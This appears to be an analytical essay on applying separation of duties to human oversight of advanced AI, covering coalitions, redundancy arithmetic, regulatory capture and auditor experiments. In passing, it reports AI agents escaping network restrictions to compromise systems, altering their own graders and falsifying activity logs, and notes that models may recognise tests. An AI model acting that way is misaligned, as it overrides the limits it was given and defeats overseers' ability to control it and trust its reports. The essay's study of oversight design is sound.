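# Separation of duties and single points of failure in human oversight of advanced AI

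## What separation of duties means for the oversight of AI

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task among several parties so that none of them can complete it alone. In an accounts office, for example, one clerk enters a payment to a supplier, another checks it against the invoice and approves it, and the bank transfers the money only after both have acted. A clerk who invents a supplier to pay himself cannot succeed unless a colleague is careless or joins in. The principle matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments must repeatedly decide what increasingly capable AI systems may do, and the company that builds a system often also judges whether it is safe enough to release.

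*Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar example, in which whoever authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. An organisation can enforce this statically, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or dynamically, by checking at the moment of use that the same person is not doing both tasks. The two-person rule is dynamic, because any authorised person may begin the operation and any other authorised person may finish it. A clerk can therefore enter payments on Monday and approve payments on Tuesday, as long as nobody does both for the same payment.

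The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a standard for the state's computer systems, says that separating duties reduces errors and forces a would-be fraudster to collude with at least one other person. The protection against fraud depends on the approver being honest, while the reduction in errors depends on the approver reading what they sign. Duties should be separated for records as well as payments. Under the US federal security control in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit.

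A single point of failure is a component whose failure, error or capture is enough to make the whole arrangement fail. In the accounts office, it may be someone the payment procedure does not mention, such as a computer administrator who can reset both clerks' passwords and act as both of them. Two terms help to identify such people. A sufficient coalition is a set of parties that can bring about an action without anyone else's consent, and a blocking coalition is a set that can prevent it by withholding consent. Under the written procedure, the two clerks together form a sufficient coalition and either can block a payment, but the administrator can act as a sufficient coalition alone. This is why Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, count separate parts under common control as one.

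### Four functions and a grant of control

In AI oversight, the equivalent of the payment is a grant of control, meaning a decision that gives an AI system, or someone directing it, new power to act. Examples include releasing a model and letting a purchasing program spend money without asking. Control is distinct from ability. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an AI agent that learns a new skill or obtains a working password does not thereby gain the authority to use it.

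In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations give control to AI one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it. The events of 2026 only partly fit this argument. They recount that agents OpenAI was training and evaluating between May and July bypassed network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. Nobody had granted the agents that access, but someone had decided to run them in an environment that failed to contain them, and separation of duties can be applied to decisions like that. When a system takes power that nobody gave it, separation of duties helps only if someone can still switch the system off.

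Oversight of such decisions involves four functions. Capability measurement is testing and investigating what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Certification is a formal judgement that a system or developer meets a stated standard. NASA (2018), for example, defines certification of a pressure vessel as a manager's formal statement that the vessel complies with the agency's requirements. Authorisation is the binding decision that a system may be trained, used or released under stated conditions. Resource maintenance is keeping, supplying and, if necessary, withholding what a system runs on, such as chips, power, keys and model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.

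### The release of a fictional model

Suppose that Alder, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), wants to rent its new model, Heron, to freight firms, where it would book ships, move money and write software as needed. A testing institute first runs Heron through 400 trial assignments. It reports that Heron does the work well, that it can break into poorly defended computers, and that in six assignments it used a password it had come across by chance. The institute does not judge whether six is too many. A certification body decides that, and it refuses to certify Heron because its published standard allows only one such incident in 400 assignments. Alder retrains the model, the institute repeats the test with new assignments and finds one incident, and the certification body certifies Heron.

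Alder still may not release anything. A licensing agency considers the certificate along with matters the standard does not cover, such as whether the freight firms could carry on by hand if Heron broke down. It licenses release to twenty firms for six months and caps the number of copies running at once. A custodian holds one of the two keys that unlock Heron's encrypted weights. The custodian confirms that the licence is in force, uses its key and supplies computing power up to the cap. If the agency has not renewed the licence when the six months end, the custodian locks the weights again.

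If one agency held all four functions, its departments could share information without contracts, decisions would come faster, and everybody would know whom to blame. But if its testers found the six incidents a week before a launch that the director had promised to a minister, the director could ask for easier assignments, reclassify the incidents as minor, raise the limit to ten, or issue the licence immediately and promise more tests later. Because the director's own staff would hold the key, Heron could start work before any outsider saw what had happened. Even an honest agency that misunderstood Heron would carry the mistake from its tests into the standard and then into the licence, and its own earlier work would seem to confirm it. An intruder who took over the agency's systems could forge a test report, issue a valid licence and steal the weights in a single breach.

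Four bodies would make most of these moves harder, but the certification body, the licensing agency and the custodian all rely on one test report. If the institute's assignments missed the situations in which Heron misbehaves, the other three bodies would consent in good faith and add no protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. The measurement could also realistically be corrupted. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, in July 2026 agents under evaluation altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Dividing oversight by function gives each body a different question to answer, so no other body repeats the institute's test. Protecting against a bad measurement requires another measurement, made by other people using other methods.

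### Two dangers that pull apart

The phrase "single point of failure" covers two different dangers. One body may be able to wrongly approve something on everyone's behalf, or its breakdown may stop everything, including work that should continue. The usual remedy for either danger makes the other worse, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that two approvers would each pass one bad request in ten and are each unavailable one day in ten, and that their errors and absences are independent. If both must approve every request, one bad request in a hundred gets through (0.1 × 0.1), but work stops on 19 days in a hundred because at least one approver is missing (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either can approve alone, work stops on only one day in a hundred, but a bad request submitted to both has a 19 per cent chance of approval. Four approvers who must all agree would let through one bad request in ten thousand,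 and work would stop on about 34 days in a hundred. The low error rates are optimistic. Real approvers share information, training and sometimes a boss, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, four approvers would pass one bad request in ten, the same as a single approver.

Much then depends on whether an AI system stops or keeps running when an overseer stops responding. Heron's licence lapses unless the agency renews it, so a strike at the agency would stop Heron at twenty freight firms. If the agency had let Heron run until further notice, the same strike would leave it running with nobody in charge. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent stop on a fixed date unless someone renews its instructions. That seems the better default for a new grant of control, but it is less obviously right for a system that a hospital already depends on.

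The rule for halting an AI system can also differ from the rule for giving it new power. Several bodies could have to agree before the system gains power, while any one of them could halt it. Rocket launches work similarly, in that controllers poll every station beforehand and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The comparison is limited because a freight network in mid-operation may not be able to wait, as a rocket on the pad usually can. Anyone who can halt Heron without others' agreement can also threaten to, and an arrangement for preventing concentrated power should take that power into account.

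### Independence, and the power to stop

Bodies with separate names may still be under one influence. A standard way of testing for this comes from software engineering, in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the work of a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s. It divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the checkers take no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Where they have to share a tool with the developer, they test the tool as well, because a fault in it could hide the same errors from both.
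- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation outside the developer's and decide for themselves what to examine, by which techniques and on what schedule.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can divert the money or use it as pressure.

NASA's *SWE-141* shows that the agency's later software rules keep the same three parts. An overseer can have any two of them without the third. The testing institute might have its own staff and director but still depend on Alder for next year's contract, which would give it a reason to phrase its findings gently. Such dependence can lead to capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing for capture by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

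US Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. This is one organisation's account of its own experience, without figures, but it explains the appeal of placing checkers inside the developer. The committee used "embedded" for checkers who are the developer's own employees and report to the same level of management as the people they check, and it found that such teams strictly have none of the three parts of independence. In AI, an embedded evaluator is instead an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting such evaluators. Depending on their contracts, these evaluators might combine early information with an outside employer and an outside budget.

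Even a fully independent evaluator may have no power over the outcome. Stop authority is the power to halt training, use or release, as distinct from the power to warn or publish. NASA calls the lesser power "concurrence", which in one of its standards means a formal record of agreement or opinion "with no authority to approve or accept risk". Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no AI laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. They add that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". This seems right, and it also applies to Heron's custodian, whose key locks the weights in one data centre but has no effect on a stolen copy elsewhere.

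Their remedy is a supervisor inside each laboratory who can both examine its work and halt it. This combines measurement with part of authorisation, which accounting practice would keep separate. The combination is less risky than it looks, because a supervisor who can only refuse cannot give anyone new power. Some risk remains, because a supervisor who has ordered an expensive halt has a motive to keep finding reasons for it.

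### How far the evidence reaches

It is hard to tell whether such arrangements would work for AI. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), merely having oversight structures can create an illusion of control, and it is hard to write testable criteria for whether oversight meets its legal requirements. The evidence that exists varies in kind and strength.

Theory can show that a certain set of parties could act alone, or that an overseer has a motive to be lenient, but not how often they would do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on several theories of governance, concede that none of these establishes that their measures will work. Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect because the experimenter can change one thing, such as who pays an auditor, and hold everything else constant. A result from accountants or programmers supports a claim about the direction of an effect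 in AI oversight much more than a claim about its size.

Case records from aviation, nuclear power and banking show what happened when lives and money were at stake. They are most convincing about how oversight arrangements fail, because one disaster under a valid certificate proves that certificates can mislead, whereas a long period without disasters may have many causes. They also concern machines that do not change their behaviour when they recognise a test, whereas an AI system might.

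Evidence from AI practice is directly relevant, but the record is short and much of it consists of written commitments. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver more than 25 per cent for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. These scores measure the commitments in companies' safety frameworks, not what happened when somebody objected to a launch. Designs that nobody has tried are the weakest evidence. A reader can check whether the parts fit together and look for a coalition that the designer overlooked, but only use will show whether a company under pressure follows the rules.

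## What theory says about separate bodies

In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out much of the theory of how to control who can act on a system. Many people were beginning to share one machine, and its designers had to stop a single careless or dishonest user from reading or altering everyone's files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists separation of privilege as a design principle. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because its owner can entrust each key to a different person, program or organisation. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock, according to the passage quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005). The passage credits R. Needham with making this observation in 1973.

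In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish certifying a protection mechanism from authorising a person. A certified mechanism can therefore still give the wrong person access if whoever authorises people chooses badly.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson based a rule on a similar distinction. They wrote about business records, where a false entry often does more harm than a leak. In their scheme, users can change a record only through approved procedures, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. A payroll programmer who could do both might write a program that overpays him, certify it and run it every month. Only the certifier may change the list of people entitled to use a procedure, so users cannot add themselves. Applied to AI, the rule would bar the body that judges a model against a safety standard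 from running the model, and bar the company that runs it from editing the list of approved uses.

Adi Shamir's 1979 method goes beyond two keys by dividing a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while any smaller number learn nothing about it. To let any two of three holders act, the dealer picks a straight line whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret and gives each holder a different point on the line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer keeps only remainders after division by 11. The line 7 + 3*x* then gives the holders the values 10, 2 and 5 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The first two holders can subtract their values to find the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which leaves a remainder of 3), then subtract the slope from 10 to get 7. The first holder alone can't rule out any of the eleven possible secrets, because a line connects that holder's point to each of them. To require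 three holders, the dealer uses a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to determine.

In a *k*-of-*n* secret-sharing scheme, at least *k* holders must combine their shares to act, and any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block action by withholding theirs. A three-of-four rule therefore still works if one holder is lost, but blocking it takes two holders. The rule also treats the shares as interchangeable. This suits the keepers of the internet's root key, who use thresholds of this general kind, better than it suits four bodies with different jobs. If any three of a tester, a certifier, a licensing agency and a custodian could release a model, the other three could release it without the tester. Another practical weakness is that whoever combines the shares holds the whole secret from then on, unless the holders use a more elaborate method that never joins the shares.

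### Four bodies and fifteen coalitions

The four bodies in the Heron example are the testing institute (M, for measurement), the certification body (C), the licensing agency (A, for authorisation) and the custodian (R, for resources). They can form fifteen coalitions. If all four must agree before a model gains new power, only the coalition of all four can approve the change, and each body can block it alone.

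Now suppose A can waive C's certificate and M's findings in an emergency, as a government might want to do if a model could help contain an epidemic. The pair {A, R} is then sufficient. M and C can no longer block, even together, because a blocking coalition must have a member in every sufficient coalition, and neither M nor C is in this pair. If A can also appoint R's head and dismiss one who refuses to cooperate, then A alone is sufficient, even though the four bodies still have separate offices and budgets and the rule that all of them must ordinarily agree is still in force.

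| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient coalition | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|
| All four must agree | {M, C, A, R} | Any one body |
| A may waive M's findings and C's certificate | {A, R} | A or R |
| A has the waiver and controls R's head | {A} | A |
| A controls R's head but has no waiver | {M, C, A} | M, C or A |
| Any three of the four must agree | Any three bodies | Any two bodies |

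The damage the waiver does depends on who declares the emergency. If A does, A and R can always use the short route. If a court or parliament, E, has to declare it, the short route needs {E, A, R}, or {E, A} once A controls R. Ancient Rome had such a limit. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, recounts that the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but only for six months, and that Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days. Rost also reports that later arrangements modelled on Rome's commonly have weaker mechanisms for getting authority back than for handing it over. A waiver for an AI system could be worse in this respect, because nobody can recall model weights that have spread.

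Appointing someone is also different from controlling them. If A chooses R's head for a single ten-year term and cannot dismiss him, the head may act against A's wishes for most of that term. Wu and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether two parties are under common control, and they advise working out the coalitions both ways where this is disputed.

Their method begins with one concrete action, such as producing a particular signature. The analyst identifies every route to that action, including software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides, and lists the parties whose cooperation each route needs. The analyst then removes any list that contains everyone on a shorter list, and the remaining lists are the smallest sufficient coalitions. In one of their examples, a device signs a document when one party sends a command and another accepts it. A third party installs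 the software updates and can also sign through a maintenance program. The smallest sufficient coalitions are therefore the first two parties together and the maintainer alone, although an organisation chart of the normal procedure would show only the first two parties.

The paper also asks four questions about any apparently independent barrier. Can the party it is meant to restrain change its rule, supply everything needed for its approval, switch it off, or bypass it? The second question raises a problem for Heron's custodian. If R releases the weights whenever it sees a valid licence, and checks nothing else, A can obtain R's consent by issuing a licence. R is still formally a member of the coalition but has no grounds of its own for refusing. Giving R its own condition, such as verifying how many copies are running, would make its consent a stronger check.

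The method has clear limits. Wu and colleagues are affiliated with a security company in Chengdu, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Their comparisons across industries are invented cases in which they change one fact at a time. When they applied the method to their company's own signing protocol, they found that the normal route requires five separately controlled parties, while a route that begins by replacing a certificate requires three. They leave open whether the deployed system has other routes. The method cannot find a route the analyst never thought of, and it does not estimate whether separate parties will collude. It can still expose a bad design with little effort, since finding that A alone suffices requires no data.

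### All to grant, any one to stop

The four-body rule makes it hard to grant power and easy to withhold it. This makes sense when wrongly granting power would do much more harm than wrongly withholding it. If wrongly releasing a model would do a thousand times as much harm as wrongly delaying it, release is worthwhile only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below about one in a thousand. One competent objector can easily raise a reasonable person's estimate above that. If the two mistakes did equal harm, the threshold would be one in two, and there would be little reason to let one doubter overrule three supporters.

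Irreversible decisions tend to resemble the thousand-to-one case. A body that wrongly delays a release can change its decision next month with better information, but it cannot undo a mistaken approval to publish model weights. The rule therefore also suits decisions to grant powers that nobody can take back. Halting a system might reasonably require more than one body's consent too if the halt would do lasting harm, as it might in an electricity grid.

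The rule has drawbacks beyond occasional delays. Restarting a halted system is a new grant, so if all four bodies must agree to it, the one that objected can keep the system halted indefinitely. A software repair may also count as a grant, in which case the slowest body determines how long a known flaw stays open. One compromise would let any body impose a thirty-day halt but require a second body to extend it. A single objector could still stop a system when time is short, but would have less power afterwards. The compromise would also give a developer a reason to wait out the thirty days while trying to persuade the other three bodies.

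### How often separate bodies err together

Real overseers are likely to share some mistakes but not all. Nobody knows the true error rates of AI overseers, but suppose for illustration that each of the four has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request. If their errors are independent, all four err together about 6 times in a million (0.05⁴).

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to correct figures of this kind. It splits the failure probability of each component, *Q*, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike every component at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to each. The probability that all *n* components fail together is then roughly

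βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

With *Q* at 5 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the shared part is 0.005 and each body's private part is 0.045. Four private errors coincide only about 4 times in a million, so the chance that all four bodies err together comes almost entirely from the shared part and is about 1 in 200. That is 800 times what it would be if their errors were independent, even though nine-tenths of each body's errors are private.

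Wrongful refusals, however, become more likely as bodies are added. If each of four bodies has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing a harmless request, and any refusal is final, about 19 per cent of harmless requests will be refused (1 − 0.95⁴).

| Bodies that must all agree | All wrongly approve, independent errors | All wrongly approve, 10% shared | At least one wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
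| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 19% |

Most of the benefit of adding separate bodies comes from the second one. If one request in ten is dangerous, adding a second body is worthwhile when a wrongful approval does more than about 10 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. Going from two bodies to four is worthwhile only when it does more than about 400 times the harm. A catastrophic risk may easily exceed that ratio, in which case the third and fourth bodies would still be worthwhile. But halving the error that the bodies share would cut the risk from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 400, while adding any number of bodies with the same shared error would barely reduce it. Money for a fifth overseer would usually do more good if it were spent on giving one of the existing four a different way of testing.

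Even 1 in 200 looks optimistic for AI oversight, for two reasons. C and A both rely on M's report, so β may be close to 100 per cent for mistakes in the report itself. Experimenters have also found that independently written programs make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, and so do different AI models.

The model also treats failures as accidents, but a developer may deliberately look for a way past the overseers. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes this point about nuclear security, where designers must prepare for intelligent attackers who may think of something the designers did not. Only one in 200 dangerous requests may wrongly pass all four bodies by chance, but a company that could study its overseers' methods, or an AI system that could recognise their tests, might find such requests much more often.

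### When another guard makes things worse

In the cases covered so far, an extra overseer at worst causes more refusals without adding safety. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra safeguards can also reduce safety. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He observed that leaders have reason to do something visible after a disaster, and that hiring guards is the simplest and most tempting option. He gave three ways extra guards can backfire.

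Sagan's first mechanism is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats the whole system. Each addition may introduce such a fault, as when a new guard is the attackers' accomplice. In AI oversight, the danger would arise if each new body received its own copy of the model weights. Every complete copy would give thieves another target, unlike a key that must be combined with other keys, which adds protection. If thieves had a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any one copy, four copies held separately would raise the chance of a theft to about 8 per cent.

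Social shirking occurs when people take less care because they expect colleagues to catch what they miss. Separating bodies by function gives some protection against this, because C cannot assume that somebody else will apply the standard when nobody else has that job. A is more exposed, since an official with a backlog of applications may read the certificate and skip the evidence.

Overcompensation is the tendency to take more risk because one feels protected. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Similarly, Alder might train a more dangerous model than it otherwise would because it expects four bodies to stop the release if anything is wrong. If the bodies would stop only some dangerous models, the public could be less safe than with one overseer and a cautious Alder.

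Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but questioned Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards everyone's effectiveness is zero. Bunn tried reducing effectiveness by 15 per cent of what remained, then by 5 per cent. He also tried a version in which guards start at only 10 per cent and encourage one another up to a force of ten. The figures below apply these assumptions and treat each guard as having an independent chance of stopping an attack. Calculated this way, nine guards in the last version are almost 100 per cent effective, which matches Bunn's own result.

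| Effect of each added guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan: subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Bunn: start at 10% and multiply by 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% |

Four guards are about as effective as one under Sagan's assumption and five times as effective under Bunn's last assumption. Bunn wrote that no public data showed which curve was right. He thought Sagan's the least plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not believe that effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards. Sagan also left out advantages of larger forces, such as being able to post guards in pairs at critical points and suffering less damage from a single traitor, who would be one of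 twenty guards rather than one of five. In the same issue of the journal, Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further, arguing that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system based on Sagan's hypotheses and added guards to it. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but it cannot settle the dispute about real guards, because the programmer determines how the simulated guards behave.

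Bunn also warned that hiring in a hurry tires the existing staff, shortens training and weakens background checks, particularly when many sites compete for the same recruits. The same could happen in AI, where few people can evaluate a frontier model and a government that created four bodies in a year might only spread those people more thinly. Bunn suggested measuring how performance changes with the size of the guard force, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged. He wanted outsiders to design the exercises because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. An AI authority could run a similar test by slipping a few models with known dangerous flaws into the review queue and counting how many its overseers catch.

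### Collusion and capture

The discussion so far has assumed that overseers are fallible but honest. Economists who study regulation have long made less flattering assumptions. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, saw a tension in models that assume regulators are benevolent and yet restrict what they may do. They suggested that the restrictions reflect mistrust, since a regulator may come to identify with the industry.

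In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) built a mathematical model in which regulators learn things about a firm that the firm would like to hide. Each regulator may offer to keep quiet in return for a share of what the firm gains. To prevent this, the government must make honest reporting at least as profitable as the bribe. They showed that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make this cheaper.

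A much simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose that Heron has two hidden defects. Alder gains 12 million dollars if both stay hidden, 4 million if one comes out and nothing if both do. A single overseer who has found both can ask for almost 12 million to keep quiet. Now suppose two overseers each examine one defect, and neither knows what the other will report. One overseer's silence is worth 8 million to Alder if the other defect stays hidden (12 − 4) but only 4 million if it comes out. An overseer who wants to be certain that Alder will accept can therefore ask for no more than 4 million. Together they can count on 8 million instead of 12, so the government can keep them honest with smaller rewards.

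The gain is even larger if either defect alone is enough to block the licence. Alder then gains nothing by bribing one overseer to keep quiet unless the other keeps quiet too, so the largest bribe it would agree to in every case falls to zero. Giving each body the power to block a licence therefore makes it less worthwhile to bribe any one of them alone.

The result depends on several assumptions. The regulators must make only "safe" offers, meaning offers that the firm accepts whatever its hidden characteristics are. Laffont and Martimort found that their result survived changes in the firm's preferences and in the order of moves, but only while this condition held. In the example, an overseer willing to gamble could demand 8 million in the hope that the other defect stays hidden, and the saving from separation would shrink or disappear. The regulators must also compete with each other.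 Two overseers who met socially or reported to the same minister could agree to demand almost 12 million together and share it. Models of this type also commonly assume that the parties can hold each other to a corrupt bargain, although no court would enforce it. Where bribes are hard to enforce, less collusion occurs in the first place, so separation prevents less of it.

Capture can also happen without any bargain. Suppose an agency has three months to write a technical standard and nobody on its staff has trained a large model. If it accepts Alder's draft, the agency meets its deadline and Alder gets a standard that suits it, without any deal between them. Separating duties among four agencies helps little if all four are understaffed and turn to Alder for the same information. Each would need its own staff and data, which is expensive.

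Having several regulators has drawbacks beyond the expense of duplication. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled a firm that answers to two regulators, one of which acts before the other. The firm kept less of the profit from its private information than it would under a single regulator, but the economy also allocated resources less efficiently. He attributed the existence of multiple regulators to governments' limited ability to commit themselves. Dividing powers can help such a government because it leaves fewer ways to soften its promises later.

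Poor coordination can hurt harmless projects most. Suppose a safe release is worth 12 million dollars to Alder, and each of four bodies that can block it attaches conditions costing 4 million. Each set of conditions looks affordable by itself, but together they cost 16 million, so Alder abandons a project everyone would have welcomed. This can happen without corruption, because an agency that orders another round of tests sees their benefit but does not bear the delay they cause elsewhere.

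Gaps between bodies can be as harmful as overlaps, because each body may assume that another is responsible for a risk. Rost, following the political economist Eric Helleiner, counts fragmented national supervision and the lack of oversight of the financial system as a whole among the failures exposed by the crisis of 2007–2008. This is a good argument for making someone responsible for overseeing the whole system. A body that could collect every finding and publish what is missing would meet much of that need without the power to grant anything.

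### Overseers who cannot follow what they oversee

All these results assume that overseers can judge what they oversee. Rost asks what would happen to separate checks if overseers could not. He imagines that governments have given a limited public role, such as verifying compliance with treaties, to an AI system far more capable than any person or institution. Human institutions may override the system and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the difficulties do not come from a hostile machine.

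He compares it with a central bank. Legislators usually know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can still hold the bankers to account by reading what the bank publishes, questioning its officials and influencing who runs it. One of these checks can be weak while the others stay strong. If a governor explains herself badly, a committee can still read the inflation figures, and politicians can replace her when her term ends.

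Rost argues that this independence would break down if the gap in ability became wide enough. Published reasoning does not help people who cannot follow it. A hearing achieves little if the committee cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and a power to punish is hard to use if nobody can recognise poor performance. Each check depends on the same ability to evaluate the system, so all of them weaken together. Rost extends the argument to the public justification of decisions and to citizens' ability to contest them.

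In the beta-factor model, this means a higher β. If half of each body's errors had a shared cause, four bodies would all wrongly approve about one dangerous request in 40. The basic error rate would probably rise too, since a harder subject produces more mistakes.

The argument is conceptual, without a formal model or measurements of its own, and Rost directs an organisation that studies this problem. He considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying tests from theories of democracy to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests produce mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and emergency powers doing less well on reversibility. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but the argument remains circular in the extreme case, where the result follows largely from the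 definition.

More depends on whether advanced AI would be opaque or incomprehensible. People could follow an opaque system's reasoning with better instruments, which research might supply, but no instrument could make an incomprehensible system's reasoning clear to them. Rost accepts that his assessment would change substantially if opacity turned out to be the real problem. He leaves aside arrangements in which several AI systems check one another. These might restore some independence, unless similar training had given the systems the same blind spots.

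In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) looked for early signs of the pattern in six existing arrangements, from statistical tools used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories. He found that public justification and the ability to contest decisions came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or halt a system. Rost, who offers the pattern as a hypothesis, made all the ratings himself. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tend to be the newest and weakest, so he could not tell whether capability or poor design caused the strain.

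If the hypothesis is right, it affects the four bodies unequally. M, C and A have to understand something about an AI system to do their work, whereas R can cut the power to a machine it does not understand. R therefore has a better chance of remaining a separate check as systems improve, provided the system cannot get round it. But R also needs to know when to act. If it waits for M, C or A to raise the alarm, it will miss whatever they miss. A licence that lapses on a fixed date does not depend on anyone raising the alarm.

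## Experiments on auditors, double checks and independent versions

Sagan and Bunn disagreed about how much each extra guard adds, and neither had measurements that could settle it. But researchers have measured other kinds of checkers, including pollution auditors, nurses, students in a simulated control room, and programs that different people wrote to the same specification.

### Who hires and pays the auditor

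In the Indian state of Gujarat, a factory with a high potential to pollute must file an environmental audit every year, and it chooses and pays its own private auditor. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and report the readings to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years running, and each of its teams may audit at most fifteen plants a year. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

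*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants and auditors were getting around these rules. Plants that reported what they paid for an audit had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Evidently many auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

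Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
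- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

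Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 28.8 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new system, the rate was 23.4 percentage points lower, or about 5 per cent. For particulates, the fine solid matter in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants placed 73 per cent of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The re-checks found only 19 per cent of readings in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

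| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the re-checks found. The improvement does not seem to come from attracting more honest firms. When a firm worked under both systems at once, it reported more violations at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it.

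Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.143 or 0.114, depending on the cap. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

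Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power at about one plant in ten. Honest measurement probably changed behaviour because another body was willing to act on it. If the licensing agency in the Heron example ignored unwelcome findings, paying the testing institute differently would do much less good.

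Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by 0.257 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. But that estimate compares one year with the next, so another change between the years could explain the rise. Higher income alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms working under both systems had the extra money and still reported differently for the plants that hired them.

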